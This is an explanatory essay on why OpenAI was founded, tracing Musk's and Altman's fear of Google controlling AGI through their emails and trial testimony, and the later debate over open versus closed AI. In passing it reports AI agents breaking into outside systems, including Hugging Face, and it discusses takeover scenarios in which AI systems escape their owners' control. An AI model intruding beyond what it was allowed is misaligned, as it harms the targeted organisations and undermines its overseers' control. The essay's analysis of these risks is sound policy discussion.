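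Musk's failed bid for DeepMind was the first action anyone took to stop Google from controlling AGI, and it came well before any plan for a non-profit. Musk proposed to replace Page's control with an arrangement funded by himself and his friends. Mallaby, who is sceptical of the motive, writes that Musk wanted the company "allegedly to safeguard it for humanity", was still bitter about the rejection a year later, and would have preferred nobody to build AI if he could not. Isaacson, who spent a great deal of time with Musk, presents the fear as sincere, and the bid is consistent with either account.

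After the sale, Page agreed to create a safety council with Musk as a member. It met once, at SpaceX. Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman attended. Musk concluded that the council was worthless and began hosting his own dinners to discuss how to counter Google. Hassabis remembers the meeting as a betrayal. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis had shared DeepMind's plans with Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and they used what they heard to "double-cross him" by backing a competitor.

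### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk has often explained his distrust of Google by describing an argument with Page about whether it would matter if machines replaced people. In Isaacson's version, they argued at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. Musk said that without safeguards AI systems might make humanity irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why that would matter if the machines were more intelligent, or even conscious, since they would be the next stage of evolution. Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page thought this was sentimental and accused him of being a "specist", someone biased in favour of his own species, and Musk answered that he was pro-human.

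Musk gave a harsher account under oath. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes him recalling that he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page thought this would be fine as long as the AI survived.

Page's side of the story comes almost entirely from other people, including at least one besides Musk, the physicist Max Tegmark. Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, recalled in his book *Life 3.0* that Page argued passionately for digital life as "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. In the same passage, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces from a Wall Street Journal essay, Page also held that restraining digital minds would be wrong and that the best minds should be left to win. So Page probably held something like the view Musk attributed to him. But believing that digital minds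 could be worthy successors is much milder than being content for an AI to exterminate everyone, and the only source for Page holding the second view is Musk's testimony.

The date of the argument is uncertain, which affects how much of OpenAI's founding it can explain. Isaacson puts it in 2013. International Business Times UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* follows a New York Times report that puts it at Musk's 44th birthday party, in 2015. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk testified his concerns crystallised at a meeting with Page in 2015, and that he told the court, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'".

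Musk had agreed in writing to Altman's plan for a new AI lab by 24 June 2015, four days before his birthday. If the insult came at his 2015 party, it was a few days too late to be the reason for the plan, although it might have made him more determined to carry it out. If it came at the 2013 party, the story fits well, since Musk tried to keep DeepMind from Page some months later. Musk may also have merged several arguments into one, because by Isaacson's account he raised the subject with Page almost obsessively. In any case, the closet call shows that he already objected to Page controlling AI by the end of 2013.

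Musk testified that Larry Page ended their friendship and refused ever to speak to him again after Musk brought Ilya Sutskever, then one of Google's leading AI scientists, to OpenAI.

### Altman's plan for someone other than Google

Musk also met President Obama alone in May 2015, explained the risk and suggested regulation. He came away thinking that Obama understood but would not act on it.

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator (YC), emailed Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought they could recruit many of the best fifty or so researchers, let a non-profit hold the technology for the world, and still pay the staff like employees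 of a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. This exchange and other emails from the period appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles messages that became public through Musk's lawsuit or that OpenAI published to defend itself.

Altman's short argument contains most of the AI labs' later reasoning. He starts from the belief that nobody can prevent AGI, so the only open question is who builds it. He does not say what Google would do wrong, and he seems to expect Musk to know. He also does not consider whether a second strong project would make Google hurry. His conclusion holds only if the new lab would be more trustworthy than Google, which depends on who would govern it.

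Altman described his plan for the lab in his next long email to Musk, on 24 June. The lab would try to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", which he described as the distributed version of the future and the one that seemed safest. A team of seven to ten people would start work in a spare YC building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it was not obvious how to do that, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

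Several details of the plan respond to the dangers of a company like Google. The researchers would be paid in YC stock, so their pay would not depend on what they built, and Altman hoped this would remove some of the conflict of interest. The person running the team would probably not sit on the governing board, and no single owner could make the decisions. Safety would be a "first-class requirement".

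Altman wanted power over AGI to be widely distributed, but he proposed giving the hard decisions to five men, including himself and Musk, who had made their names or fortunes in the technology business. Nobody outside the group would elect them or could remove them. A person who feared Google because a few rich people controlled it had no obvious reason to feel safer with this group unless he trusted its members, as Musk and Altman did.

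Altman also wanted to hold back an open letter on regulation until the lab was under way, then release it with the message that running the lab had made him think about what constraints the world needed. His first email had promised to comply with all regulation and support it aggressively, but he wanted to start the lab first. Musk had just had a discouraging meeting with the one person who might have prioritized regulation.

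### Non-profit form and independence from Y Combinator

By 20 November 2015 a board of three, Musk, Altman and Sutskever, had replaced the five governors. The three would elect two outsiders by majority vote. The project was called YC AI. Altman planned to register it as a Delaware non-profit and to write into its bylaws that staff needed the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. The researchers' contracts would refer to this rule.

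Musk objected within two hours. He thought the lab should be independent of YC but supported by it, and that Altman's version sounded like a subsidiary. He also disliked paying people a non-profit salary together with YC stock, because this confused their incentives. He suggested that "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. A C corp is the ordinary American company with shareholders.

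That suggestion is hard to reconcile with what he said in court. According to Quartz (2026), he testified, "I could have started it as a for profit and I chose not to," and explained the choice by asking what the opposite of Google would be and answering, "An open-source nonprofit". In November 2015, three weeks before the launch, he was leaning towards a company with a non-profit beside it. By 8 December he had drafted an opening for the launch announcement that described OpenAI as a non-profit free of any obligation to produce financial returns. He did end up backing a non-profit, so the testimony isn't false, but his preference was less settled than he later made it sound, and the idea of a non-profit had come from Altman in May.

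Fear of Google still explains the non-profit form fairly well. A company that owes returns to shareholders has a reason to keep a powerful technology to itself, and in their drafts both men connected freedom from that obligation with spreading AI widely. Recruitment was another reason. Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, and a lab that paid less than Google or Facebook needed something else to offer. The day the news came out, Altman reported that the new staff were cheerfully inviting DeepMind's offers because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. A non-profit that existed to keep AI out of one company's hands appealed to idealistic researchers, so the fear also helped with hiring.

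Musk's demand for independence from YC is more loosely connected to Google. Putting the lab inside YC would have been an odd way to fight control by one company, and Greg Brockman, who was organising the launch, wanted to enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". But in his email, Musk mentioned incentives and appearances, not Google. Independence also reduced the influence of Altman, who ran YC. And Musk was not strict about corporate ties, because two days later he proposed that staff might convert their bonuses into YC stock or possibly stock in SpaceX, his own company.

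The two drafts of 8 December are nearly the same. Musk wrote that OpenAI would spread AI technology as an extension of all individual human wills, so that its power would not be "overly concentrated" and would develop towards the future that "the sum of humanity" desired. An hour later Altman sent back a plainer version, which said AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". He dropped the phrase "the sum of humanity", which sounded a little like Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. Neither draft mentioned Google or explained how the founders would know what humanity wanted. The founders were relying largely on openness to distribute AI's power, although within a month Sutskever told the others they should share less as they got closer to AGI.

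### The billion-dollar pledge

The size of OpenAI's funding pledge is the decision in the emails most directly linked to fear of Google. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. On 22 November, after reading a draft of the announcement, Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number to avoid "sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever other donors did not.

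The $1 billion pledge was partly a signal to researchers considering a job that the lab would survive, and to the public that Google had a serious opponent. Musk may well have meant the promise, but most of the money never came. By OpenAI's own figures, reported in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024), the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everybody else. The total, roughly $135 million, is much closer to the original plan than to the announced one. OpenAI published these figures while defending itself against Musk, but Roytburg's report on the trial gives a similar figure for Musk's contribution, at least $38 million.

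If Musk had covered the whole difference, his share would have been about $900 million. He left the board in 2018, so it is debatable how long the promise should have bound him. The founders had based their public target on Google's spending, and then had to compete with Google using about a seventh of the target amount.

### Hiring against DeepMind

On the morning of 11 December, a few hours before the launch, Altman wrote to Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI to try to kill it. He said DeepMind's people were "literally cornering" researchers at NIPS, the field's main annual conference. He asked whether Musk minded if he raised everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year before the offers arrived. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a solid yes, and offered to phone anyone who was wavering. Altman replied that Sutskever had just given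 his word.

That afternoon Musk congratulated the new team and told them they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" by organisations they knew well, but had right on their side.

Brockman wrote in a February 2016 email that the founding researchers had each accepted $175,000, and that the day after the launch OpenAI raised this to $275,000 and asked each of them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers. He also listed what competitors were paying the people OpenAI had hired or wanted, and asked Musk and Altman how much he could offer.

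| Who | Paid or offered by | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founding team | OpenAI | $275,000, plus 0.25% in YC stock |
| New hires at OpenAI | OpenAI | $175,000, plus a bonus of about $125,000 |
| John Schulman | DeepMind | $250,000 in total; he thought he could get $300,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google Brain | $165,000, plus $600,000 in stock |
| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook | $800,000, much of it in stock |
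| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook | about $1.25 million, in a spoken offer |

DeepMind made the lowest outside offer in the table. It had offered Schulman about what OpenAI was now paying, while Facebook and Google's other AI group, Google Brain, were paying several times as much. A lab that set its pay by the market would have worried most about Facebook, but Musk's reply focused on DeepMind. He told Brockman to go higher and do whatever it took, because without the best people in the world "we will get whipped by Deepmind". The table has only one DeepMind offer, made before the counteroffers Altman had heard about, so it doesn't show how much DeepMind was prepared to spend to compete for researchers.

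In the same email, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He approved higher pay with no upper limit. The facts in Brockman's message could have justified the increase on their own, but Musk seems to have approved it because he feared that DeepMind would win.

### Musk's estimate and OpenAI's pace

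Three days earlier, Musk had said that the probability of DeepMind creating "a deep mind", by which he apparently meant something like AGI, was rising every year. He thought it might not pass 50% within two or three years but would probably pass 10%. He gave no calculation and cited only DeepMind's resources. He added that in his experience it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them.

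He concluded that OpenAI should look even harder for the best people, without lowering its standards, and work with great urgency. He also thought it needed a significant result within six to nine months, good enough for important researchers around the world to notice.

Sutskever disagreed with the estimate, replying that human-level AI required more than the one missing piece Musk had identified, the ability to form concepts. Researchers also had to solve learning without labelled examples, transferring skills between tasks, and learning over a lifetime. Systems were still doing "pretty badly with language". He said researchers lacked key ideas, which came from top people and mattered more than huge clusters of computers. He agreed that the existing team could produce a respectable result within Musk's deadline, but thought a field-changing one would take longer and carry more risk.

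DeepMind did not create AGI by 2018 or 2019. This doesn't refute Musk, because an event with a 10% chance usually fails to happen. Sutskever's list of unsolved problems does look like the better argument on what was known then, and he had far more technical knowledge. Around 2019 DeepMind actually fell behind for a while, according to the review of Mallaby's book, because it underestimated how much could be gained by training larger systems. (Sutskever's remark that computing clusters mattered less has not aged so well either.)

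Musk's rule about overestimating competitors is sensible for a company that risks only wasted effort. But when haste can itself be dangerous, a lab that exaggerates its rival's progress will take unnecessary risks, a problem Musk did not mention. These emails contain no evidence that OpenAI cut safety work in 2016, when it had no system that could do much harm, though Musk, its main funder, was already setting deadlines based on guesses about a rival's progress.

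Competing with Google also required computing power. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk draft terms from Microsoft, which would provide $60 million of computing for $10 million and get OpenAI's advice on what it offered its cloud customers. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk's reply that the terms made him feel "nauseous" and that it would be worth far more than $50 million not to look like a marketing tool for Microsoft. DeepMind had sold itself to Google to get computing power. Less than a year after its launch, OpenAI was also seeking computing power from a tech giant, though so far it was only discussing a discount.

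### What Musk and Altman said in court

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he lost because he had filed it too late, brought Musk and Altman to the witness stand in the spring of 2026. Both described Google as dominant in AI in 2015. Musk testified that Google then had all the money, computers and talent for AI (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Altman testified that he almost did not start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead that trying looked hopeless (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

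Musk's and Altman's early emails match their later accounts on this point. Altman named Google in his first message, and Musk called his side outgunned on launch day. Both had reasons to tell a flattering story about small idealists facing a giant, but neither could have been preparing for a trial when they wrote those emails.

Musk's court testimony is probably a less reliable guide to what he feared in 2015 than a note he wrote in April 2016. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he argued in court that the only way to stop AI from killing everyone was to keep it away from people who wanted to make money from it. He later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, was for-profit. His email recommending a C corp is another reason to doubt that he feared profit itself in 2015. He wrote the 2016 note to an aide after The New York Times asked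 for his reaction to Zuckerberg, who had called fears of AI "hysterical". Musk wrote that the power of AI should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why they had created OpenAI. He was writing for possible publication, but he had been saying much the same in private since the closet call.

Altman told the jury that he helped start OpenAI partly because "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". AP (2026) reports this as part of his testimony about Musk, who had wanted more control of the lab. His statement fits the plan for five governors. But Altman's 2015 emails are about a company, Google, and in 2026 he had good reason to describe the original fear in words that also applied to Musk, his opponent.

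Their testimony about Google focused mainly on Page and the company's resources. The clearest evidence that Hassabis himself was feared is a September 2017 email in which Brockman and Sutskever reminded Musk that he was "concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship". They were using Musk's own fear to argue against him about how much power he should have at OpenAI.

### How well founded was the suspicion of Hassabis?

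Hassabis hoped that a single project would build AGI, and he thought that competition would make it more dangerous. The phrase "one mind to rule the world" distorted this view. But he had gathered an unusual share of the field's best people and then brought them into one of the richest companies in the world. Regardless of Hassabis's character, anyone who thought that a small lead could become permanent had reason to worry.

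The evidence that Hassabis wanted to rule is very weak. Musk told people that Hassabis was an evil genius and, according to Mallaby, offered as proof that he had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*. Mallaby also told Mounk that Hassabis has long advocated a multilateral body for AI, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, which would set policies for governments to enforce. A would-be dictator might also call for such a body, but it would get in his way if it were created, as would the ethics committee that Hassabis asked Google for.

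Hassabis also had less power than Musk feared. Mallaby describes considerable tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who took a more short-term view of AI. Hassabis could not make DeepMind's parent company keep to the oversight terms he thought they had agreed on. If DeepMind had built AGI in those years, Google's management would probably have had more say over it than he did, so Musk's original fear, about Larry Page, was better founded than his fear of Hassabis.

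Most of this account comes from Mallaby, a biographer who spent thirty hours with Hassabis. It calls for some caution, since people who want to lead a secret project to save the world rarely describe themselves as power-hungry. David Silver, one of DeepMind's leading researchers, told Mallaby that Hassabis sincerely hated manipulating people but could hardly avoid it because of his "Jedi-level charisma," though the reviewer sees no sign of such charisma. Hassabis could have been honest about his aims and still gained more influence than he or anyone else intended.

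Altman's first proposal also closely resembled what Musk feared. It was for a Manhattan Project that would recruit many of the top fifty researchers and create the first general AI. Hassabis also thought of his secluded research centre as a Manhattan Project. The two plans differed in who would be in charge and in what would happen afterwards. Altman wanted to distribute the technology, while Hassabis wanted one careful team to keep control of the work. It is hard to tell how much each difference mattered to Musk, who had tried to buy DeepMind and was to help govern Altman's project.

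## Would sharing AI with everyone stop one party from controlling it?

OpenAI's founders responded to the fear that Google would own AGI by proposing that everybody should have it. The "Open" in the name referred to this proposal. Six days after the launch, a blogger argued that sharing AGI might get everyone killed, and about two weeks later the founders privately accepted part of his argument. The heads of the largest AI companies were still debating whether to share AI in the summer of 2026.

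A lab can publish papers about its methods, publish its code, release a model's weights, or let people use a model that stays on the lab's servers. The weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run and alter a copy of the model. The lab can cut off someone who uses its servers, but it can't take back papers, code or weights after releasing them.

### The argument behind the name

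At the launch, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would also empower Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good and together restrain the bad ones, so having many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly stronger than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

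In March 2016, a fact checker at *Wired* asked whether OpenAI thought distributing AI widely was humanity's best protection. Greg Brockman drafted a reply, published in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, saying that the most promising path was to use AI to extend individual human wills, and that many agents with about the same capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check". He added that OpenAI did not claim to have all the answers, and Musk replied "Sounds good" to the draft.

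The argument for sharing AI with everyone holds only if the AI agents are close in ability when it matters and their owners can control them, since an AI that ignores its owner isn't carrying out anyone's wishes. The well-meaning majority must also be able to stop an attack before it does irreparable harm, and people need computers powerful enough to run the AI they receive.

### Alexander's objection

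In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander first challenged the assumption that someone could control a superintelligence. He wrote that if the hypothetical Dr. Evil managed to use one at all, people should celebrate, because any human control over the first superintelligence was more than they had a right to expect. He replaced Dr. Evil with Dr. Good, who knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test his for as long as necessary, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first.

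Dr. Amoral has the advantage because skipping the tests saves time. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good, whose team would then be far enough ahead to be careful. But if Dr. Good publishes all his findings, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the machine on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the least careful person able to build the machine determines how soon it is switched on.

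Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, but he doubted both conditions. His main evidence for a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump from weak to superhuman AI, was evolution. The progression from cows to hominids with spears took about twenty million years, but nuclear weapons followed only tens of thousands of years later. He inferred that most of the practically important differences in intelligence lie within a narrow range, which AI might cross quickly.

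Alexander also argued that if AI progress is slow, there is little need to share the research with everyone, because the government would notice a company using AI to gain power gradually and break it up. If progress were fast enough for a company to defeat the American military before anyone could respond, he thought giving everyone the research would be reckless. He seems too confident about governments, which may depend on the company they are supposed to restrain, or may be the party people fear. He also treated world rule by Larry Page as a small evil compared with extinction, but someone who expects a bad world regime to last forever could reasonably weigh the two differently.

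Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied by pointing to how much computing the first human-level AI would require. If it requires a lot, a careless individual who has the plans still can't build it. This helps against the lone Dr. Amoral, but not against a careless company or state that owns enough computers.

So far, progress has looked more like Alexander's slow case than his fast one. Labs have built a long series of better models, with competitors usually months behind. But people did most of the research during that period, so it is weaker evidence about what will happen if AI takes over that work.

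### What the founders said to each other

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is blacked out in the published emails sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and Sutskever replied within an hour.

He restated the danger rather than offering a counter-argument. If a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous person "with access to overwhelming amount of hardware". It would therefore make sense to become less open as AI got closer. He said "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was right in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" to the email five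 minutes later.

In Altman's public version, people are safe because they have their own AI, while in Sutskever's their safety depends on OpenAI keeping a promise to distribute the benefits later. After building AGI and before sharing it, OpenAI would be in the position its founders did not want Google to be in.

The founders were open about some of this. Brockman also wrote in his draft for *Wired* that giving away research might not be best in the longer term, and that OpenAI might delay sharing a dangerous technology. Altman had already mentioned, in his June 2015 plan, an "ongoing conversation" about which work to open. But Altman made no such exception in his answer to Levy, and Brockman did not mention recruitment in his draft.

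### Bostrom on who gains from openness

In the fullest early analysis, a 2017 paper, Bostrom weighed two effects of sharing AI research: a lower risk of monopoly and less room for caution. He imagines a lab that needs six months of safety work after its AI is otherwise finished. With a nine-month lead, it can do the work and still be three months ahead. If published research cuts the lead to two months, a rival that skips the work finishes four months before the lab does. A lab in a close race also couldn't use a safety method that made its AI run a hundred times slower without falling behind.

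Openness doesn't spread power evenly either. When everyone has the same algorithms, the remaining advantages are computing power and data, so influence goes to those who are already rich or powerful. This is a problem for OpenAI's original plan, because in 2015 Google had far more computers than OpenAI and could read its papers like anybody else.

If ideas are scarcer than computers, openness helps small groups instead. In a simple model in a footnote, Bostrom supposes that an AI requires five key ideas and that a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each one within some period. Ten researchers who pool their work have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding each idea. If both sides must find all five alone, the team's chance is about 12% (0.65⁵) and the individual's is one in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If four of the ideas are public, the team's chance is 65% and the individual's is 10%, and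 whoever adds the last idea might take control.

Bostrom was also sceptical that many AIs would keep one another in check. Competition among modern humans did little to protect other hominid species. Openness also makes it more likely that AIs will be built from the same code, in which case they might all have the same flaw.

Bostrom also considered starting open and closing later, as Sutskever had recommended in private. This would capture the early benefits of openness and avoid most of the later danger. But a lab that can close at any time can't firmly assure outsiders that it will share advanced AI, and that assurance was one of the main reasons to favour openness. Bostrom did favour sharing safety techniques, goals and plans, which can build trust without helping a careless rival much. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, likewise treated openness as a separate choice for each aspect of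 AI development, and noted that AI safety researchers disagreed about it.

### Speed, attack and defence

These arguments depend on how fast AI improves near the human level and on whether it is easier to attack with AI or to defend with it, and both are uncertain. The table assumes that owners can control their AIs.

| | Defence is easier | Attack is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Openness works best here. Many parties stay roughly equal and can contain misuse. | Openness still prevents a monopoly, but one malicious user may do enormous harm. Sharing harmless capabilities and restricting dangerous ones looks better. |
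| **Fast takeoff** | Openness helps only if several parties take off together. Otherwise whoever uses the shared research first leaves the rest behind before they can prepare. | Openness is at its most dangerous. The fastest user may be careless or hostile, and nobody has time to respond. |

Altman's point that most people are good matters only when defence is easier than attack. Bostrom's example of the opposite case is an engineered microbe that is cheap to make but ruinously expensive to guard against. Suppose each party able to make one has a 0.1% chance per year of releasing it, by accident or on purpose. The yearly risk of a release is about 1% with ten such parties and about 63% with a thousand, even though an average of 999 in every 1,000 release nothing in a given year.

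If owners can't control their AIs, openness looks worse than secrecy in every case, because it lets more people start an AI that nobody can stop. Secrecy limits how many people can do this, but it doesn't make the AIs controllable.

### From GPT-2 to closed models

OpenAI first publicly held back a model in February 2019. It had built GPT-2, a program that continues a piece of text, and feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a small version with 124 million parameters (or weights), then versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August. It released the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November, and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

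In August, two recent master's graduates published their own reconstruction of the full GPT-2 model, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's restraint gave the public some months to prepare, but it did not stop others from building a similar model. GPT-2 was much too weak for the episode to test the fear of a dictator or a runaway machine.

OpenAI never went back to its old policy for its best models. In 2020 it described GPT-3 in a paper but didn't release the weights, and customers paid to use the model on its servers. OpenAI said that selling access would help pay for research and let it respond to misuse. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training data, and gave both competition and safety as reasons. An outsider can't tell how much each reason mattered, since either one could justify withholding the details.

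Sutskever told The Verge that year that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share so openly. This was less of a change of mind than it sounds, because his 2016 email shows that he had expected to close the research all along.

Critics had also objected to OpenAI's earlier sharing. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that DeepMind at least spent something on safety, whereas unknown groups using OpenAI's published research might not. By the time GPT-4 came out, OpenAI had met that objection by giving up the policy of openness behind its name. It released some open-weight models in 2025 but kept its most capable ones closed.

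### The dispute of 2026

The argument became urgent again in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during security tests, and a Chinese company had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed about as well as the leading closed ones. Some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. A letter dated 24 July defended open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI.

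Mark Zuckerberg has made the fullest case for broad access. In Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people discuss. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August, he gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person would win in court even when wrong, but he thinks justice would be fairer than it is now if everyone did. He also expects widely shared AI to improve computer security by finding and repairing weaknesses everywhere. He considers it most dangerous for a lab to train a powerful model and keep it for itself, however responsible its reasons sound.

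This is OpenAI's 2015 argument, and it has the same weakness, which Zuckerberg admits. He writes that an AI able to improve itself might get a hundred times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. At that ratio, a system with slightly more than 1% of the world's computing power would outmatch everyone else combined. He hopes several labs will reach this stage together, and that companies like Meta will devote the large majority of their computers to people's own goals. But if a lab gave 90% of its computers to personal agents and 10% to a self-improving system with that advantage, the system would still have about 92% of the lab's intelligence. The lab would have to pass the gains on to the agents very quickly, and he doesn't explain why it would.

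The newsletter Platformer objected that Zuckerberg treats safety as a matter of distributing power, when the more pressing question is whether people can control the systems at all. He would reply that billions of people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so wide use will show that alignment is solved. That conclusion seems hasty, because people can trust an agent that orders their groceries and still learn very little about how a far more capable one would behave.

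Broad access to AI also does not necessarily give people control over it. Digital Trends' *Mark Zuckerberg wants AI superintelligence in everyone's hands* pointed out that people who use Meta's AI will not control its infrastructure, safeguards or limits. In April, Meta had kept its flagship model, Muse Spark, closed. With the essay, it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, and promised to open a version of Spark within weeks. Nolan's *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (2025) reported that in July 2025 Zuckerberg had cited the risks of superintelligence as a reason to be careful about what Meta released.

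Dario Amodei is the most prominent defender of restrictions, though his position is milder than his opponents suggest. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Amodei thinks advanced AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". But in a statement of 27 July Anthropic opposed a ban on open weights, and Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants safety tests to be mandatory before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Nobody can withdraw released weights or easily monitor their use, and he worries that AI could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine campaign takes years.

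Amodei also doubts that openness prevents concentration of power. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026), he argues that open models only partly help, because people still need computing power to train and run them. His greatest fear is a model that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Nothing other people publish would stop that, although publishing might help them defend themselves.

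All these people have money at stake. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* notes that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Meta earns its money from advertising, and the closed labs sell access to the models they would be giving away. That is a reason to check their claims against evidence, some of which was available by late 2026.

### What the evidence favours, and what would settle it

Open models have stayed fairly close to the best ones. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the top eight models on one leading ranking were all closed, but that open ones were only a few months behind. NDTV cites an estimate of about four months. If capability doubles every year, a four-month lead makes the best models about 1.3 times as capable as the open ones, and Brockman's rough equality holds. If it doubles every month, they are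 16 times as capable. The case for openness gets much stronger if the gap stays small while AI does more of the research. But publishing older models won't prevent a monopoly if labs keep their best systems for internal use and widen their lead.

The danger of central control is also real. Kahn notes that in June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, after which the British government began to study the consequences of losing access to the best American models. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of AI through paid connections to the providers' servers, though its author works for Reflection, which builds open models. Customers who hold a model's weights can't lose access this way.

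The evidence on whether open models favour attack or defence is mixed. In July, agents from OpenAI, a closed lab, broke into the company Hugging Face. An executive interviewed in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* said Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable closed ones. This supports Zuckerberg's argument, but it is one case, and it concerns software, which people can patch in hours. Anthropic has warned that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model released in August, makes serious cyberattacks easier, and researchers have found it easy to retrain a safe open model to obey harmful requests.

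GLM-5.3 could be a rough test. The case for restriction would be stronger if investigators traced a wave of successful attacks to altered copies, and Zuckerberg's prediction would look better if defenders used the model to repair systems faster than attackers broke them. Tests of whether open models help people make biological weapons would matter more, because a good result in computer security doesn't imply a good result with vaccines.

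Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a bargain that would partly address Bostrom's worry about reversible promises. Labs would get legal protection to cooperate on security. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. A lab would therefore have something to lose if it quietly stopped releasing its models. The most advanced models would still remain in the labs' hands, so the bargain would do more to support competition than to prevent a sudden takeover.

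Neither side can safely wait for evidence of harm before changing its approach. Zuckerberg writes that Meta should adjust its strategy if examples of biological harm begin to emerge. But that would affect only later models, because other people would already have the weights of the earlier ones. Those who favour restriction would have a similar problem if the holder of the best closed model started to abuse its position, because by then there might be nobody else with an AI strong enough to resist it.

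## Why did OpenAI's founders come to fear control by one of their own?

OpenAI's founders had tried to prevent any one party from controlling AGI, partly by setting up a non-profit that nobody owned. In the summer of 2017 they agreed to start a company, mainly because they expected to need billions of dollars for computing. Elon Musk wanted to own most of the company. By late September, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman had emailed Musk that his terms could make him a dictator. In the same email they told Sam Altman that they did not understand what he wanted, and six years later Sutskever helped to remove him.

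Both sides in Musk's lawsuit quoted selectively from the 2017 emails and private notes, but the most important emails are available almost in full.

### What the co-founders asked of Musk

Shivon Zilis carried messages between Musk and the lab. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the notes she sent Musk on 28 August 2017 about a weekend conversation with Brockman and Sutskever. The two wanted to know whether Musk required absolute control, and whether he could be overruled if everyone else disagreed. Their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement to not have any one person have absolute control of AGI". Power over the company would have to be spread out after the first two or three years, whatever happened to the other founders.

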